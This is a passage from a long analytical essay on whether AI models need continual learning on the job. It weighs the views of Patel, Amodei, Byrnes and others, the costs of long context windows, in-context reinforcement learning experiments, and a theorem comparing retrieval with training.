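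Dario Amodei gave him another reason in their February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He said that training on many tasks is meant to produce a general ability rather than a list of skills. GPT-1 learned from a narrow range of text and generalised poorly. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web, and when Amodei gave it a list of house sizes and prices, it continued the pattern as a simple statistical model would, though not very well. He expects reinforcement learning on a wide range of tasks to have a similar effect.

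### The cost of keeping everything in the context

If summaries lose too much, an agent could keep the whole record. Patel estimated in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026) that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. Six months of full-time work is about 1,000 hours, or 2 million words, and the largest context windows in common use can already hold most of that. Patel puts an hour of video at around a million tokens, so 1,000 hours would come to a billion tokens, about 500 times the capacity of a 2-million-token window.

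In July 2025 he considered a billion-token window economically implausible, according to TBPN Digest (2025), because of the way attention works. Standard attention compares each token with every earlier one. For n tokens, the number of comparisons is

n(n − 1)/2 ≈ n²/2

Two million tokens need about 2 × 10¹² comparisons. A billion tokens is 500 times as many, but needs about 5 × 10¹⁷ comparisons, which is 250,000 times as many. *Lifelong In-Context Learning with Transformers Requires Parametric Forms of Attention* (McDermott, Heath and Parhi, 2026) also treats this quadratic growth as an obstacle to learning in context over a lifetime.

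The factor of 250,000 applies to reading the whole window once. Software normally stores the results for earlier tokens, so the computation for each new token grows only in proportion to the length of the context, as the chip maker NVIDIA explains. The last token in a context of a billion therefore requires 500 times as many comparisons as the last in a context of 2 million. But the stored results take up memory, which Patel puts at 320 kilobytes per token for Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta. At that rate, a billion tokens would require 320 terabytes for a single user, more than 2,000 times the size of the model's weights.

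Some forms of attention need much less computation. In sparse attention, the model compares each token with only a selection of the earlier ones. If it selects 2,000 for each token, a billion tokens need 2 × 10¹² comparisons, as many as 2 million tokens need under standard attention. The model still needs a way to choose the 2,000 without much computation, and a bad choice misses the relevant line just as a bad memory search does. Other designs compress the stored results or replace them with a record of fixed size, which limits memory use but loses detail.

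Patel has since softened this objection. In his mid-2026 essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he still wrote that a model cannot keep storing more results as it learns from more users, because this takes too much memory. But he added that researchers had many working ideas for reducing the problem, and that the network's design did not seem to be the basic obstacle to continual learning.

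A long context also has to be useful to the model. One commenter on the 2025 essay, who had worked on the problem for almost three years, proposed treating an agent's entire life as one session, but admitted that existing context windows were about a million times too short for a software engineer's career. A more serious problem is that the first few examples in a context help a lot and later ones add little. Another commenter doubted that anyone could train a model directly to use information from a trillion tokens earlier, since the training would need sequences of that length.

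Amodei calls all this an engineering problem. He told Patel that a model trained on short contexts may perform worse when it is sold with a long one, and that the remedy is to train on longer contexts and find room for the stored results. Patel pointed out that context windows had grown from about 2,000 to 128,000 tokens between 2020 and 2023 and had stayed in roughly the same range since.

Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* gives a much faster trend, with context lengths growing 30-fold a year. At that rate, a window of 2 million tokens would reach a billion in under two years. However, Transformer reported in early 2026 that Google's old Gemini 1.5 Pro could hold about 2 million tokens. The largest newer windows it mentions are about the same size, so the longest windows had hardly grown, even if typical ones had.

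### Six months of experience in one reading

Patel asked Amodei when a model would match a video editor with six months in the job. Amodei answered that a good enough system would not need the six months, because it could study earlier interviews and the history of edits, read what viewers had posted, and question Patel and his staff. The system would have to operate a computer reliably. Amodei said scores on OSWorld, a test of that ability, had risen from about 15% to between 65% and 70% in 15 months.

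Amodei's main evidence came from programming. He said that customers who complain about Claude Code seldom complain that the model is unfamiliar with their code or hasn't worked at their company for a year. Patel replied that programming is unusual because the code serves as an external memory. Amodei took this as support for his view, arguing that if a new engineer needs six months to understand the code and a model can read all of it at once, the context has replaced six months of learning.

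Both points can be true. Context can replace months of experience where a written record contains what the worker would have learned. The retailer's agent can find the currency unit by querying the database, but there may be no record of why the finance manager distrusts one supplier's invoices. So Patel's third claim, that notes cannot convey what workers learn, is doubtful for jobs with good records and more plausible for the rest. Companies could also record much more than they do now.

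Patel also questioned programmers' good reports. He cited a study in which experienced developers working on code they knew well felt that AI tools had made them more productive, when they were about 20% less productive. Amodei replied that the gains inside Anthropic were unmistakable, and estimated that coding models sped up its work by 15% to 20% overall. The study did not test learning on the job, but if users misjudge even their own speed, their complaints are also weak evidence about what the models lack.

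Amodei thinks two existing methods may be enough. Broad training already gives a model far more knowledge than any one employee has. Learning within the context then does something like human learning on the job, though he called it "a little weaker and a little short term". He reckons a million words would take him days or weeks to read. He said the two methods together may produce "a country of geniuses in a data center", but he did not know for sure. He added that Anthropic was also working on continual learning. His company sells fixed-weight models, so he has an interest in this answer.

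Patel's ratings fit it to some extent. He gave models five out of ten in June 2025 and, for choosing clips, perhaps seven out of ten in February 2026. None of them had learned anything from him, so the improvement must have come from better models or tools. These are casual scores for slightly different sets of tasks. He also told Amodei that he still hires people because an editor can get better with feedback, while a model stays at seven.

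### Other limits on what models can do

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed in a comment under the essay on Dwarkesh Podcast that learning on the job is very useful and that mass automation of office work needs further progress. But he denied that training has to be very unlike human learning. He suggested that people on the job mostly notice when something has gone well or badly and adjust, and that a company could train a model similarly, using comments from colleagues and the model's checks on its own work. Models are worse than people at judging their own work and learn less from each example, but he regards these as differences of degree. He thinks fine-tuning and a little reinforcement learning would solve Patel's podcast tasks if companies offered them as an easy-to-use feature.

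Greenblatt's remedy is to update the weights, so none of that supports keeping them fixed, but his other objection does. He wrote that for most useful tasks, the limit is something other than learning on the job. In programming, the agents of mid-2025 could not match people who had three hours, usually because they were bad at acting as agents or became confused. A better way to learn from last month's work would not have helped much with that. Greenblatt rejects the step from Patel's claims to Patel's conclusion because a model can lack an ability that workers have and still be kept from doing their jobs by something else.

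This objection has weakened. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released eight months later, is about 12 hours. As other obstacles shrink, the lack of learning on the job could become the main limit on more tasks. METR's tasks can't show whether this has happened, because they need so little background.

In *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, Nathan Lambert argues that continual learning as Patel describes it makes no difference to the path AI is on. He expects researchers to solve it eventually, but thinks the solution will bring a new type of AI rather than a refinement of present models. Like Greenblatt, he disputes Patel's conclusion. He also predicts that larger systems will become indistinguishable from human learners, which contradicts the claim that context can never convey what practice does. But Lambert considers existing models to be AGI already, so he and Patel are partly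 judging them by different standards.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes a different experience in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*: once the technology is ready and he has worked out how to get an AI to do something, he considers the matter settled. That is a good answer for a task that stays the same, such as formatting a transcript, but less convincing for an editor whose employer's tastes change. Mowshowitz also believes that models stuck at roughly their current level would still have "a transformational impact" (quoted in Transformer). This conflicts with Patel's low estimate of their economic effect but not with what he says about learning, because models could have a very large effect by doing separate tasks without replacing many employees.

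### A world larger than any model

Ilya Sutskever, who runs the company Safe Superintelligence, agrees with Patel that the lack of continual learning is a major bottleneck. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed give a more general reason for this view, which they call the big world hypothesis. They explain it in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview about Oak Lab, the company they founded to build agents that never stop learning.

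They argue that the world is far more complex than any agent in it, if only because it contains other agents of similar complexity. Two of the largest AI systems, for example, could not fully model each other. Every agent therefore has to rely on rough approximations, which work best when they fit the part of the world the agent is currently in. When the agent moves to another part, or that part changes, the approximations have to change too.

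Suppose the retailer's agent has room for only one number, its forecast of the average order, and that orders average $40 in summer and $60 in winter. The best fixed forecast is $50, which is wrong by $10 all year. An agent that keeps adjusting its forecast is wrong by $20 when the season changes, but is soon almost right. A bigger agent could store both seasonal averages, but it might then have no room for regional differences. An agent with room for those too might still have none for changes in fashion or competitors' sales.

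Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, make the idea precise. They treat the agent as a program running inside a larger computation, its environment, so the environment always has greater capacity than the agent. They propose a goal called interactivity, which an agent does well at if its future behaviour is complex but still predictable from its past experience. They argue that any agent that stops learning is suboptimal under this goal.

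The argument depends largely on the choice of goal. The experiments measure interactivity as the drop in prediction error that comes from continuing to learn, compared with an agent that has stopped. A frozen agent therefore gains nothing on this measure, however well it might answer questions about sales. Even with continued learning, ordinary deep networks struggled to sustain interactivity, while simpler networks without nonlinear units did better as they grew.

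The hypothesis also leaves open where the changes should be stored. The retailer's agent can write "orders now average $60" in a file without changing its weights. Sutton and Javed establish that an agent needs lasting change of some kind, which hardly anyone in this dispute denies. Their argument supports Patel's claim that developers cannot train in everything beforehand. As an example, Sutton says he cares what the investors in front of him are thinking, and no artificial training data could tell him that. But an agent could ask them and save the answers in a file.

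Javed accepts that some of what an agent learns can stay in its context, but insists that the weights must change too. He says a fixed model has already learned how to respond to changes in its context, and how it responds never improves. He points to people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. After decades of relying on that sense, they cannot walk at first, but over two or three years some learn to do it again by watching their feet. This is a strong example of what a brain can do, but walking is a bodily skill, and few office workers ever have to relearn something so basic.

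### Changes of position since 2025

Several of these people have said when they expect models to learn on the job. *AI 2027*, which one of them helped write, is a scenario of very fast AI progress.

| Date | Speaker | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June 2025 | Patel | Even odds by 2032 that AI learns any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person |
| June 2025 | A writer of *AI 2027*, commenting on Patel's essay | Even odds by the end of 2028 |
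| December 2025 | Patel | Another 5 to 10 years for continual learning at human level |
| February 2026 | Amodei | A good chance of solving continual learning in one to two years; about even odds of an AI equal to an editor with six months' experience in one to three |

The *AI 2027* writer disagreed with Patel only about timing, arguing that once AI is better than people at programming, research will speed up and flexible learning will soon follow. In December Patel called a similar argument very implausible, because automated researchers without a child's basic ability to learn would have to solve a problem that people have failed to solve for decades.

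Amodei was already optimistic about continual learning, and in February 2026 he kept that view but added that most of the economic effect could come without it.

In June 2026 Patel moved further, conceding that companies can train models in advance on the common tasks of a software engineer or an accountant. He said this is enormously profitable because they pay for the training once and use the result in billions of sessions. This concession limits his claim about training beforehand to the less common parts of a job.

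Patel also has a new argument for those parts. A thousand copies of a model can practise the same programming task, but nobody can rerun an election campaign or the founding of a rocket company a thousand times. An agent can learn such work only from scarce real experience, most of which companies now throw away. Patel still holds that notes cannot pass on new skills, but his picture of late 2027 relies on long contexts as well as weight updates. In it, an agent works alongside someone for a week with everything in its context, and if the person approves of the result, training transfers what the agent learned to the weights.

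## The argument that a fixed network cannot imitate a learner

Patel objects that a written note holds too little. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how brains learn, thinks a fixed-weight model would fall short even if its context held everything. He uses "continual learning" strictly, to mean continually building new concepts on top of old ones. He argues that a network with fixed weights cannot pick up this ability by imitating something that has it.

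### A million updates in a frozen network

Byrnes's example of a learner is the deep Q-network, a program from 2013 that taught itself to play Atari games such as Breakout. For each situation s and action a, it estimates a value Q(s, a), the points it can expect if it takes that action. In the simplest form of this method, called Q-learning, each move corrects one estimate:

new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

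Here r is the number of points the move scored, s′ is the situation it led to, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The number α sets the size of the correction, and γ makes later points count for a little less. Suppose that moving the paddle left has an estimated value of 2, scores no points immediately, and leads to a situation whose best action is worth 5. With α at 0.1 and γ at 0.9, the estimate rises to 2 + 0.1 × (0 + 4.5 − 2) = 2.25. The next correction to the estimate for the preceding move will use 2.25 instead of 2, so later updates depend on earlier ones. The deep Q-network makes these corrections by changing its weights.

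Suppose someone trains a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict every move of a deep Q-network during its first million updates, then freezes the transformer's weights and has it play by choosing the most likely next move. Byrnes accepts that a transformer can copy a fixed level of skill, but he doubts that the frozen copy would discover new strategies over the next 10 million moves, as a real deep Q-network might. To keep up, the copy would have to reproduce the effect of the Q-network's weight changes using only its activations, the temporary numbers a network computes as it reads.

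One obstacle is that a network has a fixed number of layers. In the constructions of von Oswald and colleagues, one layer of attention carries out one step of gradient descent, and Byrnes accepts that a network can imitate a few steps this way. At that rate, a network with 100 layers can imitate only 100 steps of a learner that has taken a million, and a longer context does not add layers.

For some learners, a network could calculate the result of training without carrying out every step. In the earlier example of fabric prices, the prediction after k steps is 6 × (1 − 0.5ᵏ) dollars, so the network could calculate the prediction after a million steps directly. Nobody knows such a formula for a deep Q-network, where each update also affects which moves the program tries next. Byrnes concludes that the only practical way to find out what a large learner becomes after millions of updates is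 to carry them out, which means running the learner itself, with weights that change.

### An ideal imitator and a real one

In theory, a perfect imitator could do it. Solomonoff induction is a mathematical ideal that makes predictions by considering every possible computer program:

P(next move | record) ∝ Σ 2^(−length of p)

The sum is over all programs p that output the record so far followed by that move. Each program is weighted by its length in bits, so one that is ten bits shorter than another counts 1,024 times as much. One of these programs is the deep Q-network playing its game. As the record grows, programs that predict wrongly drop out of the sum. The predictions then approach what the learner would do, including its later improvements, but no real computer can run this procedure.

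Training a transformer searches only the far smaller set of computations that a network of a given size can do in one pass through its layers. Training picks the one closest to the deep Q-network, but even that one may match it poorly over millions of steps. Searching directly for a learning algorithm also takes a great deal of computation. Byrnes notes that even ambitious attempts choose among options that take about 100 bits to describe, far fewer than the code of a real learning algorithm takes.

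Critics have replied that this is a weakness of transformers, not of imitation. A recurrent network carries a block of numbers from one step to the next. If the block were large enough, it could hold the learner's weights, and the network could update them at each step. Byrnes accepts this in principle, but he expects that no practical training method would find such a network, and that the network would need many orders of magnitude more computation than the learner it imitates.

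### Chain-of-thought reasoning

Language models can also write a chain of thought before they answer. Every token they write goes back into the first layer, so a model with 100 layers that writes 10,000 tokens can do a million layers of computation in sequence. This seems to remove the limit on the number of steps, but Byrnes says his argument still holds for 10,000 passes with reasoning.

Byrnes's reason is that the model's weights are the same at the last token as at the first, so it reads its own notes as it would read a stranger's. If the notes explain a new concept using five others, each of which depends on several more, the model has to make sense of all of them in a single pass before it can choose a useful next token. A person's brain changes as she studies, so when she rereads her notes a week later, she already understands the concepts. Byrnes grants that a model could follow a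 program written in its context step by step, as Schuurmans's model did, but he thinks it could do so without understanding anything.

This argument is weaker than the one about layers, because a later pass doesn't have to rebuild an explanation if an earlier pass has written down the conclusion. Critics add that reinforcement learning could teach a model to write explanations that suit its own early layers, and to look for a better one when an explanation fails. One of them concedes that today's models are bad at this and that it might be very inefficient. The channel between passes is also narrow, since each token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits from the top layer back to the bottom. The model can also reuse stored results from earlier tokens, but a result from layer 50 is available only from layer 51 upwards.

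### The sealed datacentre and the unknown textbook

Byrnes takes Amodei's phrase "a country of geniuses in a data center" literally. He imagines sealing a country of real geniuses in a data center, with a virtual world to live in, and opening it after the equivalent of 100 years. He would expect to find new sciences and schools of philosophy, but not if the data center had held language models with fixed weights, however long their contexts.

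Byrnes uses the country of geniuses in a datacentre to show how much being a "genius" involves. Its inhabitants have to produce knowledge that nobody gave them and then build on it for decades. His argument is about long periods. He thinks future models might match what such a country does in one minute, because people can't absorb many new concepts in a minute either. One critic objected that people also need data, and that babies sealed in a box would never learn to talk. But Byrnes's geniuses are already educated and have a world to explore, and in mathematics they could make a lot of progress without new observations.

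The second thought experiment tests whether a long context can replace weight updates. Someone puts a huge textbook of an entirely unfamiliar science into a model's context without changing the weights. The model has all the information, so poor retrieval or a short context window could not explain a failure. Byrnes predicts that the model could not understand, criticise or extend the science. If he is right, longer contexts alone would not let the models keep building on their own discoveries over their 100 years, because they would not understand those discoveries well enough.

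Researchers could run a version of this by training a model from scratch on text stripped of all linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices. They would then give it linear algebra textbooks and ask difficult questions that the books don't answer. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail, even with the notes of the mathematicians who invented the subject. He says nobody has tried this.

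He does offer some indirect evidence. Companies spend billions of dollars a year on pretraining data. People who do very original work report that models fall back on familiar concepts, and models have more trouble with private software that has many unusual, interdependent parts. This evidence fits his view, but it equally fits the milder view that models learn new concepts from context slowly and unreliably. GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 with fixed weights, although a puzzle game has far fewer interdependent concepts than linear algebra.

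Byrnes makes a similar argument about databases. He imagines an adult from 30,000 BC who has the contents of 1,000 modern textbooks and instructions to invent a cheaper laser scanner. This person couldn't understand a safety rule about pulsed lasers without knowing what a laser, a pulse and a nanosecond are, and would need years of study before starting the work. A critic answered that textbooks contain organised explanations as well as facts, and that language models already understand a great deal. Byrnes agrees about existing fields and limits his claim to new ones. This is hardly a problem for the retailer's agent, which already has the concepts it needs to understand a price column in cents.

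### Algorithm distillation

DeepMind researchers had already tried something close to what Byrnes thinks impossible. In *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) ran ordinary reinforcement-learning programs on many small tasks and recorded everything the programs did as they went from random play to skill. They trained a transformer to predict the next action from stretches of this record. Then they froze its weights and gave it new tasks with an empty context, and the transformer improved from one attempt to the next.

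In one set of tasks, an agent starts in the middle of a dark room of 9 by 9 squares and has 20 steps to find an invisible goal. Its only inputs are its own position and whether it has just received a reward. In another set, it must find an invisible key and then an invisible door, each of which can be in any square, so there are 81 × 81 = 6,561 possible tasks. The training data covered fewer than 2,000 of these, yet the frozen transformer became nearly optimal on mostly new tasks. A transformer trained only on expert play usually failed to explore or improve, so the records of gradual improvement mattered.

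Byrnes doubts that the transformer learned how to learn, and he cites a critique of the claim. *Caution when interpreting DeepMind's in-context RL paper* argues that the tasks in a dark room differ only in where the goal is. The agent can wander until the context includes a successful attempt, then go back to where that attempt ended. This rule would account for most of the improvement. In the 9-by-9 room, the agent needs only about 6 bits of information to identify which of the 81 squares holds the goal. With a key and a door, it needs about 13 bits. A deep Q-network that starts from random weights has to learn far more.

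The context was also short. Laskin and colleagues found that the transformer needed two to four attempts in its context to become nearly optimal, and it kept nothing older than the context window. A short context is enough when one success reveals the answer. If the same action had different results at random, an agent would have to estimate the odds from many attempts, most of which would no longer be in the context.

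One experiment that is harder to dismiss used a game with ten levers and 100 pulls. The odd-numbered levers were better 95% of the time during training, and the even-numbered levers were better equally often in the test. The frozen transformer did almost as well as the standard algorithm it had imitated, so it had learned to explore rather than just memorising which levers to prefer, although trying every lever and staying with the best is a very simple method.

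Laskin and colleagues also report that their transformer needed less experience than the programs it imitated. Byrnes gives this little weight, since a student may be quick only because it has already seen its teacher's best strategy. He proposes cutting off the training record while the teacher is still improving, then checking whether the frozen student goes on to beat everything in the record, as the teacher would. Laskin and colleagues' result is real but does not pass this test, because they ran the source programs until the programs had fully learned each task, and the transformer still ended up slightly worse than them.

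### Later experiments with larger models

By 2026 researchers had applied the same idea to a much wider range of tasks than a dark room. *Vintix II* (2026) tests a model on 46 unseen tasks from 10 domains. With a few expert demonstrations in its context, the model reached at least 78% of the demonstrator's performance in four domains, including 102% in one. On robot-arm tasks with new goal positions, it scored 85% without any demonstrations. But a score relative to the demonstrator mostly measures how well a model catches up with an expert. It can't show whether the model would go on to find strategies that no expert had used.

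*VLRLA* (2026) applies the approach to a robot-control model called π0.5. The researchers recorded the model's behaviour while training improved it on six tasks, and then trained a version to adapt from such records in its context. Its success rate rose by an average of 17.6 percentage points on those six tasks and 7.3 points on six new ones. On the original six, it also did better on average than the same base model after GRPO, which changes the weights. A rival method trained on the same data without the rewards did worse on three of the new tasks and equally well on the rest. So some ability to adapt probably carried over to new tasks, but the gain there was less than half as large, and far from the open-ended improvement that Byrnes has in mind.

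### Fixed networks that carry out the updates

Liang and Lai (2026), in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, built fixed networks that perform a learner's updates directly. The learner is very small, and its parameters are a short list of numbers. This list goes into the network's context with a record of recent actions and rewards. The network outputs an improved list, the learner uses it to act, and the software puts the list and the new record into the context for the next round. Because the list retains what the learner has learned, old experience can drop out of the context without being lost, and the number of rounds no longer depends on the number of layers.

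*From Policy Evaluation to Off-Policy Control* (Mo, Zhao and Kong, October 2026) proves a similar result for Q-learning, the method in Byrnes's example: a transformer with two layers of attention can carry out a slightly softened Q-learning update. The network uses an average that strongly favours the best next action, whereas Q-learning uses only that action's value. The temperature, τ, controls how strongly the average favours the best action. If two actions are worth 5 and 4, the average is 4.99 when τ is 0.2 and 4.73 when τ is 1. As τ approaches zero, the update approaches ordinary Q-learning.

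Mo and colleagues also trained such networks on 46.4 million random tasks, each with nine situations and four actions. With its weights frozen, the trained network did about as well on unseen tasks as the softened algorithm it had learned from. It preferred the same action as ordinary Q-learning almost every time.

So a frozen network can carry out a learner's updates on tasks it has never seen, and it can learn to do so from examples. This goes beyond what Laskin and colleagues showed. But Mo and colleagues gave their transformer much more help in training than Byrnes's receives in his story. They supplied the correct new parameters for every training example and fixed in advance which parts of the context it could compare, while Byrnes's transformer receives only the learner's moves.

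The learner was also tiny, with only 36 parameters. To update them, the network used four 182-by-182 matrices, with about 132,000 entries in total. The same design would need about 100d² entries for a learner with d parameters, or 100 trillion for a million parameters. Most of the entries are zero and the rest follow a simple pattern, so a better design could probably use far fewer. Training also gets harder as the update approaches ordinary Q-learning. In the worst case that Mo and colleagues analyse, halving τ requires 32 times as many training steps. The result shows that a frozen network can run a learning algorithm, which Byrnes had already accepted in principle. So far, it doesn't refute his practical claim about large learners.

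### Training by reward and training by the agent

Companies train language models by reinforcement learning as well as by imitation, so a proof about pure imitators would not cover them. Byrnes believes that imitation still accounts for most of what the models can do. Even if it doesn't, he thinks no kind of training, including reinforcement learning, can teach a frozen network to stand in for millions of steps of a large learning algorithm. Reinforcement learning could still help, because if a task takes weeks and the agent can complete it only by learning along the way, the training directly favours networks that learn well from their context.

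One critic objected that the same argument would have seemed, ten years ago, to rule out language models doing eight hours of expert programming, since that involves learning an unfamiliar codebase. Byrnes answers that this isn't learning for a language model. He thinks a person who had spent 100 years reading 2 billion lines of code, day and night, could do METR's 8-hour tasks by recombining what they already knew. He may well be right, but his view is hard to test with ordinary benchmarks, because he can explain any success as recombination. The linear algebra experiment and the shortened training record would be fairer tests.

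An agent can also write and run training code. For the biologist who was looking for macrophages, an agent could collect labelled slides and train a small network to recognise the cells. This would change the small network's weights but not the language model's. Byrnes would count this as learning in weights, done by the training code. So his argument doesn't rule out a fixed-weight agent getting some of the benefits of training, although the language model itself would not gain any new concepts. He also doesn't count every change of weights as the kind of learning he means. For example, he excludes Doc-to-LoRA, which turns a document into an adapter.

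Byrnes thinks today's language models can imitate a person as they are now, or as they would be after a month of studying an established branch of mathematics, but not the process of learning a field that is missing from the models' training data. One critic thinks that automating AI research may not require learning of that depth, because the field already has well-developed concepts and many easy improvements left to find, and Byrnes's argument is compatible with this. Byrnes does not conclude that language models are stupid or that they can't lead to superintelligence. He expects that someone will eventually invent real continual learning, and that it will run as ordinary code that changes weights.

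## The argument that retrieval generalises less well than training

Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026) argue in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* that an agent that stores its experience as text and searches it may need far more examples than a trained model before it can handle combinations it has never seen. They call the stored text a memo and reserve "memory" for lasting changes in the model itself. Their claim applies to a few thousand examples, whereas Byrnes's argument is about learners that take millions of steps.

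### Novices and experts

Part of their case comes from psychology. In 1981 Chi and colleagues found that beginners in physics group problems by what appears in them, such as an inclined plane, while experts group them by the principle that solves them, such as conservation of energy. Xu and colleagues infer that people become experts by reorganising what they know, and that collecting more examples is not enough. They say this happens in the brain as the hippocampus passes memories of single events to the neocortex, partly during sleep. They call a fixed-weight agent a frozen novice because it has no such process, however large its database grows.

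Xu and colleagues accept that such an agent may improve a great deal with its notes, but they object that the improvement disappears when the notes are missing.

The comparison with novices fits the memory search better than the model. When the problem involves an inclined plane, a search by resemblance may return other inclined-plane problems, even if the useful record is about a falling ball and relies on the same principle. But a released language model has been trained on a lot of physics text and can often name the principle that solves a problem. If the agent files its notes under those names, it can search by principle too. The model is more likely to lack a principle that was not in its training text, such as a rule that exists only inside one company.

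### The theorem

Suppose the retailer has 100 discount codes, and a company rule decides how much a customer saves by using two at once. In the theorem, the codes are the concepts, k is their number, and the number of different pairs is

N = k(k − 1)/2 = 4,950

The agent has seen the correct saving for n of these pairs and has stored them all. The theorem generously supposes that it always finds a stored pair and answers it correctly. For any other pair, the search returns some of the stored examples, and the fixed model can reason about them at any length. The crucial assumption is that its accuracy on these unseen pairs never exceeds some figure ᾱ, which is below 1. Its accuracy over all pairs is then at most

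n/N + (1 − n/N) · ᾱ

If the target accuracy is 1 − δ, this expression has to be at least 1 − δ. Multiplying by N and collecting the terms in n gives

n(1 − ᾱ) ≥ (1 − δ − ᾱ)N

and therefore

n ≥ [(1 − δ − ᾱ)/(1 − ᾱ)] · k(k − 1)/2

For a 90% target, δ is 0.1. If ᾱ is 0.6, the fraction in brackets is three quarters and the agent needs at least 3,713 stored pairs. If ᾱ is 0.85, the fraction is a third and the minimum is 1,650 pairs. At 0.89, the minimum is 450. Once ᾱ reaches 0.9, the model may already meet the target on pairs it has never seen, so the theorem sets no minimum. Below 0.9, the minimum grows roughly with the square of k. With 200 codes and ᾱ at 0.6, it would be 14,925 pairs.

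A trained model doesn't need to have seen most of the pairs, because it uses the examples to pick a rule and then applies that rule to every pair. By a standard result in learning theory, a suitable learner needs a number of examples of order

[d · log(1/δ) + log(1/β)] / δ

Here β is the permitted chance that an unlucky sample leads to a bad rule, and d measures how flexible the set of candidate rules is. When the answers are yes or no, d is the largest number of pairs for which the set contains a rule for each possible pattern of answers. The number of codes doesn't appear in the formula, although d may grow as the number of codes grows.

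With β at 0.05, the formula gives 53 examples for d = 1 and about 2,330 for d = 100. But "of order" means these figures could be off by a constant factor, which the theorem does not specify. If the constant were 2, the figure for d = 100 would be about 4,665, which is nearly all the possible pairs and more than retrieval's minimum of 3,713. Even if it were 1, training could need more examples than the 1,650 that retrieval needs when ᾱ is 0.85. So with 100 codes, the theorem shows a clear advantage for training only if the rule is simple. For large enough k, the advantage is certain as long as ᾱ stays clearly below the target and d grows more slowly than k².

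### What the assumption takes for granted

Xu and colleagues illustrate the gap with arithmetic. The concepts are numbers, and the rule is to multiply two of them, add a secret constant c, and keep the remainder after dividing by a prime number p. Suppose p is 101 and the agent learns that 7 and 20 give 50. Their product, 140, leaves a remainder of 39, so c must be 11. This one example determines the answer for every other pair, so d is 1.

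The learner needs so little data because it already knows the form of the rule and only has to find c. A fixed model with the same information in its context could do the same subtraction or run a line of code, and then save "c = 11" as a note. Xu and colleagues expect a fixed model to do badly because language models are poor at this kind of arithmetic when p is large. That weakness in calculation has little to do with where the agent keeps its examples.

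The theorem has the same imbalance. It assumes that the learner has the right set of candidate rules and a way to choose among them, and that the fixed model cannot find the rule from the same examples. It also holds ᾱ constant while the store grows. Suppose the retailer's customers get the larger discount plus half of the smaller, so codes for 20% and 10% give 25%. A capable model might work this out from ten stored cases. Its accuracy on unseen pairs would then be close to 100%, and a thousand more codes would require no more cases.

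It is also uncertain whether fine-tuning is a suitable way for a language model to learn. Xu and colleagues themselves cite Ye and colleagues' finding that 90% of the weight changes in ordinary fine-tuning added nothing to a model's knowledge, and respond by calling for more targeted ways of changing weights.

Can anything guarantee that ᾱ stays low? If the saving for every pair of codes were an independent random number, the stored pairs would reveal nothing about the others, and no model could do better than guess. But training couldn't predict random numbers either. For rules with some structure, Xu and colleagues use Fano's inequality, which limits how reliably anyone can identify one of M equally likely rules from K examples:

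P(wrong rule) ≥ 1 − (K · log|Y| + log 2) / log M

|Y| is the number of possible answers. In the arithmetic example, M and |Y| both equal p, so a single example makes the right-hand side negative and the inequality rules nothing out. In general it gives a limit only while the context holds too few examples to pin down the rule, and a larger context can remove that limit. A low chance of naming the exact rule doesn't imply bad predictions, either, since two rules may differ on very few pairs. The revised paper corrects an earlier version on this point.

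The main claim has changed too. In the earlier version, Xu and colleagues described a ceiling on performance that neither a larger context nor better retrieval could raise. They now say that evaluators have to measure ᾱ for the complete system, that better prompts and better retrieval can raise it substantially, and that the theorem does not apply once ᾱ reaches the target. In their replies to critics, however, they still write that retrieval cannot provide the missing rule "regardless of window size". The new claim is sound but much weaker: if a fixed model generalises badly from examples, the store has to compensate by covering more cases.

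They expect this to happen with knowledge missing from pretraining, such as recent clinical protocols or one firm's legal conventions. That is plausible, but not all such knowledge follows a simple rule. Drug interactions, one of their examples, don't reduce to a short formula, so d would be large and training would also need many examples.

Current context windows can also hold many examples. At 30 tokens each, 2,330 discount cases would take up about 70,000 tokens. An agent could therefore often hold in context all the material a trained model would learn from. The comparison then depends on how well models generalise from that material when they read it in context and when they are trained on it. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested this on a frontier model with equal computing power for retrieval and training.

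### Lessons stored in a second model

They describe *ParamMem* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) as their most direct experimental evidence. It builds on Reflexion, in which an agent writes criticism of its own attempts, and allows up to five attempts at each problem. Yao and colleagues had noticed that agents often repeat the same criticism, and that agents with more varied criticisms solved more problems, so they trained a second model to supply new ideas. For programming, GPT-4o-mini wrote lists of likely mistakes for about 8,200 problems, and the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on these lists with a LoRA adapter. For questions that draw on several passages of text, the second model instead learned to break the question into parts.

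During the test, the second model writes new text before each attempt, and the agent reads it in its context. The main competing method, DoT-bank, retrieves the agent's own solutions to similar problems. The table shows the percentage of problems solved when the agent was also Llama-3.1-8B.

| Test | Who wrote the training examples | With retrieval | With the second model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
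| HumanEval (programming) | GPT-4o-mini | 79.56 | 82.93 |
| MBPP (programming) | GPT-4o-mini | 64.82 | 67.00 |
| HotpotQA (questions on several passages) | GPT-4o-mini | 72.00 | 78.33 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA (the same kind) | GPT-4o-mini | 80.33 | 88.67 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | GPT-4o-mini | 73.02 | 67.99 |
| HumanEval | Llama-3.1-8B | 79.56 | 78.05 |
| HotpotQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 72.00 | 76.33 |

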